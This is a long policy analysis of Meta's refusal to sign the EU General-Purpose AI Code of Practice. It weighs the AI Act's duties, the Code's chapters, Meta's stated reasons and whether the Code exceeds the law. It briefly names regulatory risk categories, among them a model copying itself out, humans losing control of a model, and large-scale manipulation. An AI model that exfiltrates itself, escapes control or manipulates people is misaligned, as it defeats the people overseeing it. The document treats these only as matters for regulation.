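# Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

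## What Meta declined to sign, and what signing changes in law

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary and describes how developers of AI models can comply with the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Eight days later Meta, which develops the Llama models, announced that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, objected that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025).

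That may fully explain the refusal. Meta may also have wanted to protect its practice of releasing models for anyone to download, or to avoid the safety obligations that make up most of the Code. But we can infer Meta's motive from its refusal only to the extent that signing would have changed something, and the Act was about to bind Meta whether or not it signed.

### The duties in the Act

The Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a model. Article 3(3) (reproduced alongside *Article 101* on artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines this as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The European Commission's answers on who is covered include firms outside the EU and count downloads, cloud services, programming interfaces and integration into an app as ways of reaching the market. A developer that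 gives its model away, or offers it only inside its own chat app, is therefore still a provider. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model usually is not, because it becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. As a working indicator, the Commission looks at whether a model generates language, images or video and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total is a rough measure of how much computing went into a model. The Commission allows for exceptions, since a model above the threshold may be narrow and one below it may be versatile.

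*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives every provider of such a model four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rights holders' reservations against text and data mining. Finally, it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

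Providers have more duties if their model carries systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model carries this risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the level that indicates a model is general-purpose. Compute is only a proxy for capability. According to Recital 111, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after people start using it.

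A rough calculation shows where the line falls. On the day Meta refused, the Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). For some large language models of the "dense" kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the European Commission (2025) approximates training compute there as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

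where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training run. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes out at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the line. With 400 billion parameters and the same text the figure is 3.6 × 10^25, well over it.

A provider whose model crosses the threshold, or is going to, must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue at the same time that the model lacks the capabilities the threshold is meant to identify, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

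*Article 55*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, adds four duties for these models:

- **Evaluation.** The provider must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole Union, whether they arise from developing the model, releasing it or using it.
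- **Incident reporting.** The provider must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies. In the Commission's reading this includes serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself out.
- **Cybersecurity.** The provider must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

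The Act requires a developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify how, as the AI Safety Newsletter pointed out when the Code appeared. Neither the developer nor the regulator could be sure what would count as enough. The EU tried to fill that gap with the Code.

### The Code

Drafting began in July 2024, and the AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead it. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rights holders and member states contributed. The three rounds of consultation included some 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The experts worked in four groups, whose chairs and vice-chairs presented the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and took comments on it until 30 March 2025. The final text was due on 2 May (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's New AI Rulebook*)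 but came out more than two months late. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counts the published Code as the fourth version, after the three drafts.

The Code has three chapters, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises. The first two, on transparency and copyright, concern every provider of a general-purpose model and correspond to Article 53; the third corresponds to Article 55. Under the transparency chapter, signatories agree to fill in a standard Model Documentation Form, keep it for at least ten years, and normally answer requests from downstream companies within 14 days. Under the copyright chapter, they agree, among other things, to collect only lawfully accessible material when crawling the web, to obey machine-readable opt-outs such as robots.txt files, and to give rights holders a contact point for complaints.

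The Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments on managing systemic risk. It applies only to models that carry such risk, so it concerns only a handful of companies. It is also by far the longest chapter. Of the 40 measures EPRS counts in the Code, 32 are in this chapter, five in the copyright chapter and three in the transparency chapter.

Providers can sign the chapters separately. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as a signatory of the safety chapter alone, so xAI must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. If Meta objected only to the safety chapter, or only to the copyright chapter, it could have signed the rest. The Commission also set no deadline for signing, and signatories may withdraw at any time.

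### What a signature does

A provider has the same duties under the Act whether or not it signs the code, but signing changes how it can prove that it meets them. Article 53(4) allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, and Article 55(2) uses the same wording for models with systemic risk. Under both provisions, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

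The paragraphs of the Act just described grant a presumption of conformity to providers that follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European bodies adopt at the Commission's request. Under such a presumption, a device from EU product law, the authorities must treat a product as compliant until someone shows that it is not. Following a code of practice does not create this presumption, because codes are a stopgap until those standards exist. The Commission draws the same contrast in its guidelines. Some accounts nonetheless give the Code more force. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, for example, says that EU regulators "will assume" that a provider following the Code meets the corresponding legal requirements, which sounds like a presumption of conformity. The Code's copyright chapter states that following it does not guarantee compliance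 with copyright law, on which the courts decide.

The benefits of signing are real but less definite. The Commission has undertaken to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code, which makes supervision more predictable. It also promised that during the first year it would treat a signatory that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Signing may also lower a fine, though the sources differ slightly on this. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount, while the guidelines say only that it "may" treat them as a mitigating factor.

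According to the Commission, companies that do not sign the Code must report to the AI Office the measures they have taken and explain how those measures satisfy the Act. It suggests they do this with a gap analysis, which compares their own measures with those in the Code. The Commission says they may also receive more requests than signatories for information and for access to their models for testing, throughout a model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

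The gap analysis is awkward for a company that rejects the Code as overreach, because the company could have to explain, measure by measure, where and why its practice departs from the text it refused. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) noted on the day of Meta's announcement that the Commission regarded the Code as the benchmark for showing compliance. But the Commission offers the gap analysis as an example, and its guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A non-signatory that thinks the Code demands too much is free to say so and to defend a different approach based on the wording of the Act.

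### Dates, powers and fines

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 18 July 2025 | Meta refuses to sign; the Commission publishes its guidelines |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

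When Meta announced its decision, the Code did not yet have legal effect. A signature helps to prove compliance only once the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have found the code adequate. They did so on 1 August, two weeks after Meta's announcement, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Meta could in principle have waited for that confirmation, or signed afterwards.

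The other dates reduced the immediate consequences of refusing. Every model that Meta already had on the EU market that July fell under the 2027 deadline. A new model had to comply from 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not punish a provider that fell short. The obligations were still law under the guidelines throughout that year, but no one could enforce them, so the Commission's promise of patience towards signatories was worth less in 2025 than it might appear.

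The Commission's new powers took effect on schedule. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) and Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) both reported the change. The Commission can now demand information, run its own evaluations of models, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. Under *Article 101* (European Commission), it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider has a right to be heard first, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

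The percentage determines Meta's maximum fine. PPC Land reported that Meta's revenue was $56.31 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Three per cent of that is about $1.7 billion, and the cap is based on a full year's revenue.

Refusing to sign is not an infringement, so the Commission cannot fine Meta for it. It can fine a provider for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or withholding access to a model, even if the model complies with the rules. Non-signatories can expect more such requests, and so have more chances to mishandle one. But signing does not prevent the Commission from questioning a provider. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the whole Code, about safety incidents.

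### Meta's position in December 2026

Meta has signed no chapter of the Code. As of 9 September 2026, the Commission's list named 21 signatories of the full text and xAI for the safety chapter only, but not Meta. No later signature had been reported by early December. In July 2026 Meta did sign a separate EU code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, and the Commission lists it as a signatory alongside Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. That code does not affect the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

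For any general-purpose model it has placed on the EU market since 2 August 2025, Meta must satisfy the Commission that it meets every applicable duty through alternative adequate means. The Act's confidentiality rules cover whatever Meta submits, so outsiders who want to know how it manages systemic risk have to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

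## What Meta said, and three explanations of the refusal

Kaplan gave Meta's reasons in a LinkedIn post on 18 July 2025. TheFly's *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* quotes six sentences of it. He says that Europe is "heading down the wrong path on AI", that the Code creates legal uncertainties for model developers, and that some of its measures go far beyond the scope of the Act. He predicts that this overreach will "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe and stunt the European companies that want to build on them. He adds that businesses and policymakers across Europe have already spoken out against it.

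### The claims and the omissions

Kaplan doesn't say what the legal uncertainties are. The Code was supposed to remove uncertainty, but a code can also create it, for instance if its terms are vague or if signing commits a company to rules that nobody has written yet. Industry critics made both complaints about the drafts, but Kaplan makes neither in his post.

Kaplan's claim about scope is easier to check, because anyone can compare a measure of the Code with the article it is meant to implement. He makes no such comparison.

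Meta's claim about economic harm is a forecast that other companies shared. Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it was still concerned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development and deployment in Europe. It signed anyway, so a company could have this concern without refusing to sign.

In the post, Kaplan cites no article of the Act and no commitment in the Code. He treats the Code as a single unit, although providers can sign its chapters separately. He doesn't mention safety or systemic risk, which take up most of the Code, or open models, which he had brought up in February. The missing article numbers prove little in a LinkedIn post. Brevity is a less convincing explanation for his silence about the separate chapters, because Meta went on to sign none of them.

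### The letter from European companies

To show European support, Kaplan wrote that 44 of Europe's largest businesses, "including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP", had signed a letter calling on the Commission to "Stop the Clock". The letter is real, but it supports him less than he suggests.

The EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of companies led by the investment firm General Catalyst, publishes the letter on its website. The signatories ask the Commission for a two-year pause before key obligations of the AI Act take effect. The pause would cover the duties for general-purpose models, due in August 2025, and those for high-risk AI systems, due a year later. The signatories complain of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" EU regulations, so they share Kaplan's general view. But they wrote before the Code came out, so they could not have been objecting to its final text,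 and they mention it only to point out that it was late. Kaplan blurs the difference between objecting to the Code and objecting to the Act by moving from "this Code" to "this regulation" within two sentences.

heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* counted 46 heads of companies, forums and associations behind the letter when it appeared, and the initiative's website now lists nearly 60 names. Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral are among them. Bosch, Siemens and SAP are not, either on the website or in the list that RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* printed at the time. Siemens Energy did sign, but it is a separate company from Siemens.

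Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, had declined to sign a letter asking for a delay because he thought it didn't go far enough, according to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*. Techzine says Google and Meta were among the companies that sent a letter, so it isn't certain which letter Busch meant. He and Christian Klein of SAP both wanted the EU to revise its AI legislation. Kaplan was therefore roughly right about their views but wrong that their companies had signed. Three days later, LatestLY's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI code of practice* quoted the same passage with "over 40" businesses and no company names. Kaplan may have corrected the post in the meantime, though LatestLY doesn't mention an edit.

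RCR Wireless also noted that the signatories never dispute the principles of the Act. They wanted more time and simpler rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had said she would consider a postponement, but according to heise only if the Code was not ready in time. The Code's publication on 10 July weakened the case for the pause that the companies and Meta wanted.

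### Meta's statements before and after

Meta had stayed out of a voluntary EU scheme before. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that Meta, Apple and X declined to join the AI Pact, under which companies pledge to apply parts of the Act early. About a hundred others joined, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI.

Meta announced its position more than five months before the Code was final. At a company event in Brussels on 4 February 2025, Kaplan said that the draft added rules going beyond the Act "in ways that are, frankly, unworkable", and that Meta wouldn't sign it as it stood. *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive* (Kroet, 2025) reported these remarks alongside Mark Zuckerberg's promise the month before to work with President Trump against countries trying to rein in social media platforms. *Meta says future European AI Code of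 Practice is “infeasible”* (Stieffatre, 2025) reported a more specific complaint from the same event, that the Code put unnecessary hurdles in the way of Western open-source models. It added that eight digital-sector lobby groups had told the Commission in January that the draft exceeded the Act.

Nover's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* reports that another Meta executive, public policy director Chris Yiu, told an audience in Stockholm later that month that strict European regulation had delayed the company's AI-enabled Ray-Ban glasses. His complaint was about European rules in general and doesn't bear on any duty in the Code.

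Kaplan's wording in February left room for Meta to sign a better draft. He was talking about the second of the three drafts. The experts revised the text twice more before July, but his main objection hardly changed. The revisions may have left the measures he objected to in place, or Meta may already have decided to refuse any version close to the ones on offer. Without a list of the provisions Meta objected to, an outsider can't tell which.

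In the German parliament's register of lobbyists, Meta's German company, Facebook Germany GmbH, asks for a pause in implementing the Act, a longer enforcement timetable and better coherence with the EU's copyright directive and its Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms. Lobbyregister (2026) still listed that request at the end of March 2026. A second record in Lobbyregister (2026) shows that the company sent one of its papers on the subject to the federal digital ministry on 23 May 2025. So Meta was lobbying for a pause well before the European companies published their letter.

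Meta has kept lobbying over the Code since refusing to sign it. On 30 September 2025 its German company registered a further aim, to have the Code, the Commission's guidelines and the Commission's transparency templates revised and harmonised. Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2025) still listed that aim in June 2026. The Code evidently still matters to Meta, even though Meta hasn't signed it. But the entry, like the post, doesn't identify any measure that Meta wants to change.

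### How others responded

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Bloomberg that providers who don't sign "will have to demonstrate other means of compliance" and may face more scrutiny, according to Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*. His reply described how the Act works but didn't answer Meta's charge of overreach.

Several members of the European Parliament already thought the Code was too weak. In March 2025, Benifei, Artigas and colleagues protested to the Commission about the third draft in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*. Brando Benifei had steered the Act through Parliament, Carme Artigas had negotiated it for the member states, and the other signatories came from parties ranging from the centre-right to the Greens. They objected that the draft had made it "suddenly entirely voluntary" to assess and mitigate various risks to fundamental rights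 and democracy, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

They were not much happier in July. Benifei said that model providers had "obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. He and four colleagues also accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on risk. One of them, the German conservative Axel Voss, wrote that the group still thought the Code narrowed the Act and created legal uncertainty. A few days later, Kaplan described the uncertainty in almost the same words, but to make the opposite case. He wrote that policymakers had spoken out against the regulation, but didn't mention that some of the best-informed ones wanted a stricter Code.

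Some in industry made more precise objections than Meta did. On the day the Code appeared, Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, criticised the safety chapter's requirement of open-ended risk identification, under which developers of the most capable models must keep searching for conceivable risks that nobody has listed in advance. One can argue about whether the Act requires this, but Kaplan's complaint is less definite and so harder to debate.

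### Three explanations

Kaplan's post is weak evidence of Meta's motive, because he would probably have written much the same thing whatever the real reason was. Accusing a regulator of exceeding its powers is a respectable public objection, as useful to a company that mainly wants to avoid an expensive safety process as to one with a sincere legal grievance. Kaplan was also speaking for a company that wanted the Act itself delayed. Meta's conduct is better evidence, especially where it went against the company's own interests.

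**A legal objection.** The simplest reading is that Kaplan meant what he wrote. A voluntary code for demonstrating compliance with a law shouldn't demand more than the law does. A company that signs a code with extra duties accepts those duties and invites the Commission to supervise its compliance with them. If Meta believed the Code went too far, it made sense to decline and use the route the Act provides for non-signatories.

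The German register holds two unsigned industry papers that make this case far better than Kaplan did. Neither names Meta, so they show what a serious legal objection looked like but aren't evidence of what Meta thought. *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, written by a group of model providers, makes the phrase "legal uncertainty" concrete. Signatories would have had to commit to following future guidance and templates that the AI Office hadn't yet written. The companies also argued that the draft made the AI Office an interpreter of copyright law, a role that belongs to the courts.

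*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* concentrates on outside testing. The draft required developers of models with systemic risk to use external assessors, whereas Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows internal or external testing as appropriate. The paper argues that qualified assessors are scarce and that evaluation science is too new to justify requiring them. It also objects to reporting "near-misses" when the Act refers to serious incidents, and to rules on the qualifications of a company's own evaluators. These complaints are specific enough for a lawyer to test, but they concern drafts that the experts went on to revise.

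If this explanation is right, one would expect Meta to eventually say which provisions exceed the Act and to sign any chapter it didn't object to. One would also expect it to comply with the Act by other means, with its own safety practice covering everything in Article 55 even if it omits the Code's additions. The paper on the third draft still called for cutting several items from the documentation form, but it welcomed the transparency section's closer fit with the Act. This explanation therefore doesn't fully account for Meta's refusal to sign even the transparency chapter.

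Copyright may partly explain the refusal. Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU's AI Code of Practice* reported the refusal in light of the Code's limits on collecting copyrighted material, and the German register shows that Meta wanted the Act brought into line with the copyright directive. This might explain why Meta refused the copyright chapter, but not why it refused the safety chapter, which it could have signed alone, as xAI did.

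One possible explanation is that Meta wanted to protect its open releases. It built its position in AI partly by publishing the weights of its Llama models, the trained parameters that anyone can then download and run. After releasing the weights, a developer can't see what people do with the model or recall it. A duty to monitor use or control access may therefore be routine for a company that keeps its model on its own servers but impossible for one that gives the model away.

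Kaplan made the complaint about open-source models himself in February 2025. The paper on the second draft objects to a measure that would have required developers to use their licences to make other companies evaluate the systems they built on a model. It calls this contrary to open-source principles and impossible to comply with. The companies also thought that the security commitment, which included rules for storing weights and restricting access to them, was badly suited to the open-source ecosystem. They added that monitoring a model after its retirement is even harder when the model is open.

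If this explanation is right, the disputed duties should be hardest to meet for open-weight models, and other developers that publish their weights should have similar difficulties with the Code. Meta should also keep its best models open. If it began to withhold them, it would no longer face those special difficulties, and protecting openness could not explain why it still hadn't signed. Such a change would not settle what Meta intended in July 2025, since companies change their plans. Kaplan dropped the open-source argument from the July post, although European companies that build on free models would have been receptive to it. This is slight evidence against the explanation. Perhaps the later drafts had met the objection, in which case it can't have been the main reason for refusing the final Code.

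**Unwillingness.** Meta may not have wanted to follow the safety chapter, or to have a regulator check whether it did. It could still have cared about safety, since a developer might test its models thoroughly and yet refuse to commit in advance to criteria for acceptable risk, or to give the AI Office a detailed report on each model.

Critics of the industry had argued along these lines before Meta's decision. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* urged the Commission to resist corporate pressure and predicted that companies would adapt to firm rules and eventually profit from them. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reported that the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had concluded that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages from early on" in the drafting. If Benifei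 is right about the concessions, Meta turned down a text that its industry had already softened. But these critics were writing about the industry as a whole. Lobbying against the Code doesn't set Meta apart, because Google also attacked the draft in public and then signed.

The better argument for unwillingness is that Meta had an incentive to refuse. Refusing let it avoid the most demanding part of the Code and carried little risk in 2025, when the Commission could not yet impose fines. Meta had already stayed out of the AI Pact.

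This explanation predicts large gaps between Meta's own safety framework and the chapter, especially in the parts that bind the company or open it to outside inspection. It also predicts that Meta would close those gaps only if forced to, for example when the Commission's enforcement powers arrived or another jurisdiction imposed similar duties. If Meta closed them well before anyone could force it to, that would count against the explanation. Improvements that coincide with a legal deadline are harder to interpret, because Meta's models were becoming more capable over the same months, and more capable models need more precautions regardless of the law.

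A single measure can give a company all three of these reasons to refuse. The second draft would have required developers to give outside evaluators "grey-box and white-box" access, meaning a partial or full view of a model's internals. The companies' position paper called this a red line, arguing that the AI Act leaves external testing optional and that such access would endanger their security and intellectual property. A developer that publishes its weights has much less to fear from such access, since outsiders can already inspect the model, but it may still not want an evaluator's assessment filed with the AI Office.

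## Whether the Code goes beyond the AI Act

Kaplan was partly right that the Code goes beyond the Act. Some parts require more than Article 55 does, and the clearest example is outside evaluation of a model before its release. Most of the other disputed measures make a vague duty specific, which is the purpose of a code of practice under the Act.

### What the Act asks a code to contain

Article 55 states its four duties in general terms: evaluation "reflecting the state of the art", mitigation of "possible systemic risks at Union level", reports of "relevant information about serious incidents" and "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". It sets no limit on acceptable risk and doesn't specify who should do the testing. Almost any detailed commitment therefore looks like an addition when compared with Article 55 alone.

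But Article 56, which covers codes of practice, is the fairer standard for judging the Code. Under that article, a code should cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. It should address the "type and nature" of systemic risks and the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing them, all in proportion to the risks. Recital 116 adds a "risk taxonomy" and "specific risk assessment and mitigation measures". The lawmakers evidently expected a code to contain details that they had left out of Article 55. They didn't give its drafters unlimited discretion, though. Recitals also help to interpret a regulation but don't create duties themselves.

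The drafters cut some measures because the Act didn't support them. In notes attached to the third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, they explained that they had removed a requirement to record how many businesses and end users a model had, because the Act didn't call for it. They had also dropped the monitoring of retired models, partly because it seemed hard to do for open-weight models. Model providers had made the same complaint in their paper on the second draft. So by March the drafters had removed some of what Kaplan might have had in mind when he called the second draft unworkable.

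### External evaluation

Under Recital 114 of the AI Act, providers should test their models, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", which a company could reasonably read as a choice. The final safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) removes most of that choice by requiring qualified outsiders to evaluate a model in addition to the company's own team. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model poses no materially greater risk than one that already counts as safe. It can also do so if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

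Earlier drafts went further than the final Code. The first provided for testing by the AI Office as well as by third parties, and The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* pointed out that the Act contained no such audits. The third draft made outside assessment a separate commitment. Companies would have needed it for every systemic risk they had identified, although they would have had until November 2025 to find an assessor. The final Code moves the requirement to an appendix and asks for outside evaluations of the model rather than of the risk as a whole. It also lets a company disregard minor gains in capability when it compares its model with a safe one, but it drops the November grace period.

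The industry paper on the third draft based its claim of overreach partly on Recital 114, and the best reply relies on the recital's words "as appropriate". A developer has a commercial interest in finding its own model safe, so one can argue that internal testing alone is appropriate only when a new model adds little risk, and the Code's exception covers roughly those cases. The think tank interface (2025) argued during the drafting that stringent third-party assessment was vital to the integrity of safety processes. That may well be right as policy, but it doesn't show that the Act already requires outside evaluation, so Kaplan had a point about this measure.

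Signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to their models after release. This has some basis in the Act, since Recital 114 mentions "post-market monitoring", though it leaves the method open. The last round of drafting made the requirement easier for companies like Meta to meet. The third draft accepted "fully open-sourcing" a model as an alternative to a research access programme, but its glossary reserved that term for models whose code and training data were also public, with no restrictions on use. The final version of the chapter lists publishing the parameters as one way to give access, but a developer may still have to share the version with the fewest safety mitigations, which it may not have published.

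### The four specified risks

Every signatory must assess four risks: that its model helps people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, that humans lose control of it, that it enables large-scale cyberattacks, and that it manipulates people on a large scale. Article 55 doesn't list any risks, but Recital 110 covers the first three almost by name. It mentions lower "barriers to entry" for weapons development, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and "offensive cyber capabilities". Manipulation has a weaker basis in the recital, which refers to disinformation and to harm to democratic processes.

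The Code's list of four kinds of systemic risk makes a vague duty in the Act specific and adds little to it. Under Article 56 the drafters must identify types of risk, and Article 55 refers to "possible" risks, which a company can't rule out without assessing them. A critic can object that the Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than the Code does. Under Article 3(65) the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market. Whether a particular model poses such a risk is a question of fact, and the critic can say that the Code settles it in advance for the four kinds. But a company that has to assess a risk can still find that its model doesn't pose it.

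The final Code also defines the manipulation risk more narrowly than the third draft did. The draft's guidance was that the risk existed unless a company could rule out "without reasonable doubt" that its model would enable manipulative or deceptive techniques. The final version drops that test and concentrates on the targeting of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Besides assessing the four specified risks, a signatory must compile a list of others that its model could pose, and Bitkom complains that this makes risk identification open-ended. The list draws on five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These types come from the Act's definition of systemic risk, so Bitkom's objection is hard to sustain on legal grounds. It has more force against some of the examples that signatories must consider, such as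 risks to "non-human welfare", which have no obvious source in Recital 110. The requirement also became more demanding after the third draft, in March, which required companies to add other systemic risks that they could reasonably foresee and presented the wider list for "potential consideration". The final chapter prescribes a process for identifying these risks.

### Acceptable risk and the decision to release

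The Code contains two requirements that Article 55 of the AI Act does not. Signatories must write down in advance how they will decide whether a model's systemic risk is acceptable, and they may proceed with the model only if it is.

The requirement to set a criterion for acceptable risk is easy to defend, because without one neither the company nor the AI Office can tell when the company has done enough to mitigate risk. Recital 114 refers to "risk-management policies", which normally include such a criterion. The Code also lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable. By March, the experts had removed the second draft's common scale for all signatories, and the final text no longer requires criteria to match best practices endorsed by international bodies or guidance from the AI Office.

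The promise not to proceed with a model whose risks the company judges unacceptable is closer to an addition to the Act. Under the Act, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, whereas under the Code the company undertakes to hold back its own model. Article 55 requires providers to reduce risk, and a company might think it has done that even though some risk above its own limit remains. In practice the difference is small, because a company that released a model after judging its risks unacceptable would struggle to show that it had mitigated them.

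A separate argument concerns timing. Recital 114 calls for evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first release, so the Code adds nothing by requiring a full assessment by then. Its measures during training are more open to challenge. Signatories run lighter tests at points they choose during development, and they must have a safety framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model. Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" from the Act before a model reaches the market, and a company could argue that the Code brings some of it back in. However, Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from "development", and a provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen before release. Articles 2(8) and 55 are consistent if a provider that releases a model must answer for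 risks it created while building it. How they apply to a model that never reaches the EU market is less clear.

The third draft intruded further into development than the final chapter does. It would have required companies to set and document their testing milestones before training began, to send the AI Office an assessment of each new model within four weeks of notification, and to consider telling the office about powerful models that they only used internally. The final chapter loosens the milestone requirement and omits the other two.

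### Near misses and public summaries

The industry paper on the third draft also objected to the treatment of near misses, which the Code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The third draft would have required a report on an incident to include any known near misses that preceded it. In the final text, Samwald and colleagues have a company report patterns that it can reasonably connect to a serious incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". Neither version required a company to report a near miss when no incident followed. Earlier warning signs are plausibly "relevant information" about an incident, so the reporting duty stays close to the Act. A signatory may also have to reassess its framework or update its report on a model because of a near miss. That goes further, but it serves the duty to keep assessing risk.

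The Code also replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with specific deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Code adapts these deadlines from the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. They make a company's duty more certain, even if it might dislike them.

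The Code's publication requirement has less basis in the Act, which requires a public summary of training content but no public account of a model's risks. The second draft would have made companies publish redacted versions of their safety frameworks and model reports. To bring the text closer to the Act, the experts limited this in the third draft to cases where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The final version keeps that condition and requires only summaries.

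The argument for the publication measure is that publication can itself reduce risk because, according to the third draft, people outside the company might detect a danger sooner or prepare for it better. But lawmakers chose to require publication for training content and not here, so the measure adds a little to the Act. It doesn't add much because a signatory that thinks publication unnecessary for managing a risk can say so and publish nothing. That is a weakness from the point of view of Benifei and the other MEPs who complained in July about cuts to public transparency.

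### Other changes between March and July

Most of the late changes made the Code lighter, but a few made it stricter.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments on systemic risk | 16 | 10 |
| Protection of unreleased model weights | At least security level 3 on a scale by the research institute RAND, or equivalent | A goal the company sets, which must cover non-state attackers and insiders |
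| Retaliation against staff who report risks | A separate commitment not to retaliate | Not retaliating is one example of a healthy risk culture |
| Updates to the report on a model | After material changes | Also every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Keeping records of incidents | 36 months | Five years |

The US law firm Paul, Weiss wrote in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the drafters had "stripped back" the detail on safety frameworks and emphasized general principles more. This weakens the argument that the Code is too prescriptive. It also makes the Code less definite, which matters for Kaplan's other complaint, that the Code creates legal uncertainty.

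### Web crawling and infringing outputs

EU law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rights holder hasn't reserved that use. Article 53 requires providers to "identify and comply with" such reservations but doesn't specify how to recognise one.

The Code's copyright chapter goes beyond the AI Act. It makes the Act's duty specific by requiring signatories to use crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages a website's owner wants crawlers to leave alone, and to look for other suitable machine-readable signals. It also requires them to respect paywalls and similar barriers, but this largely restates copyright law.

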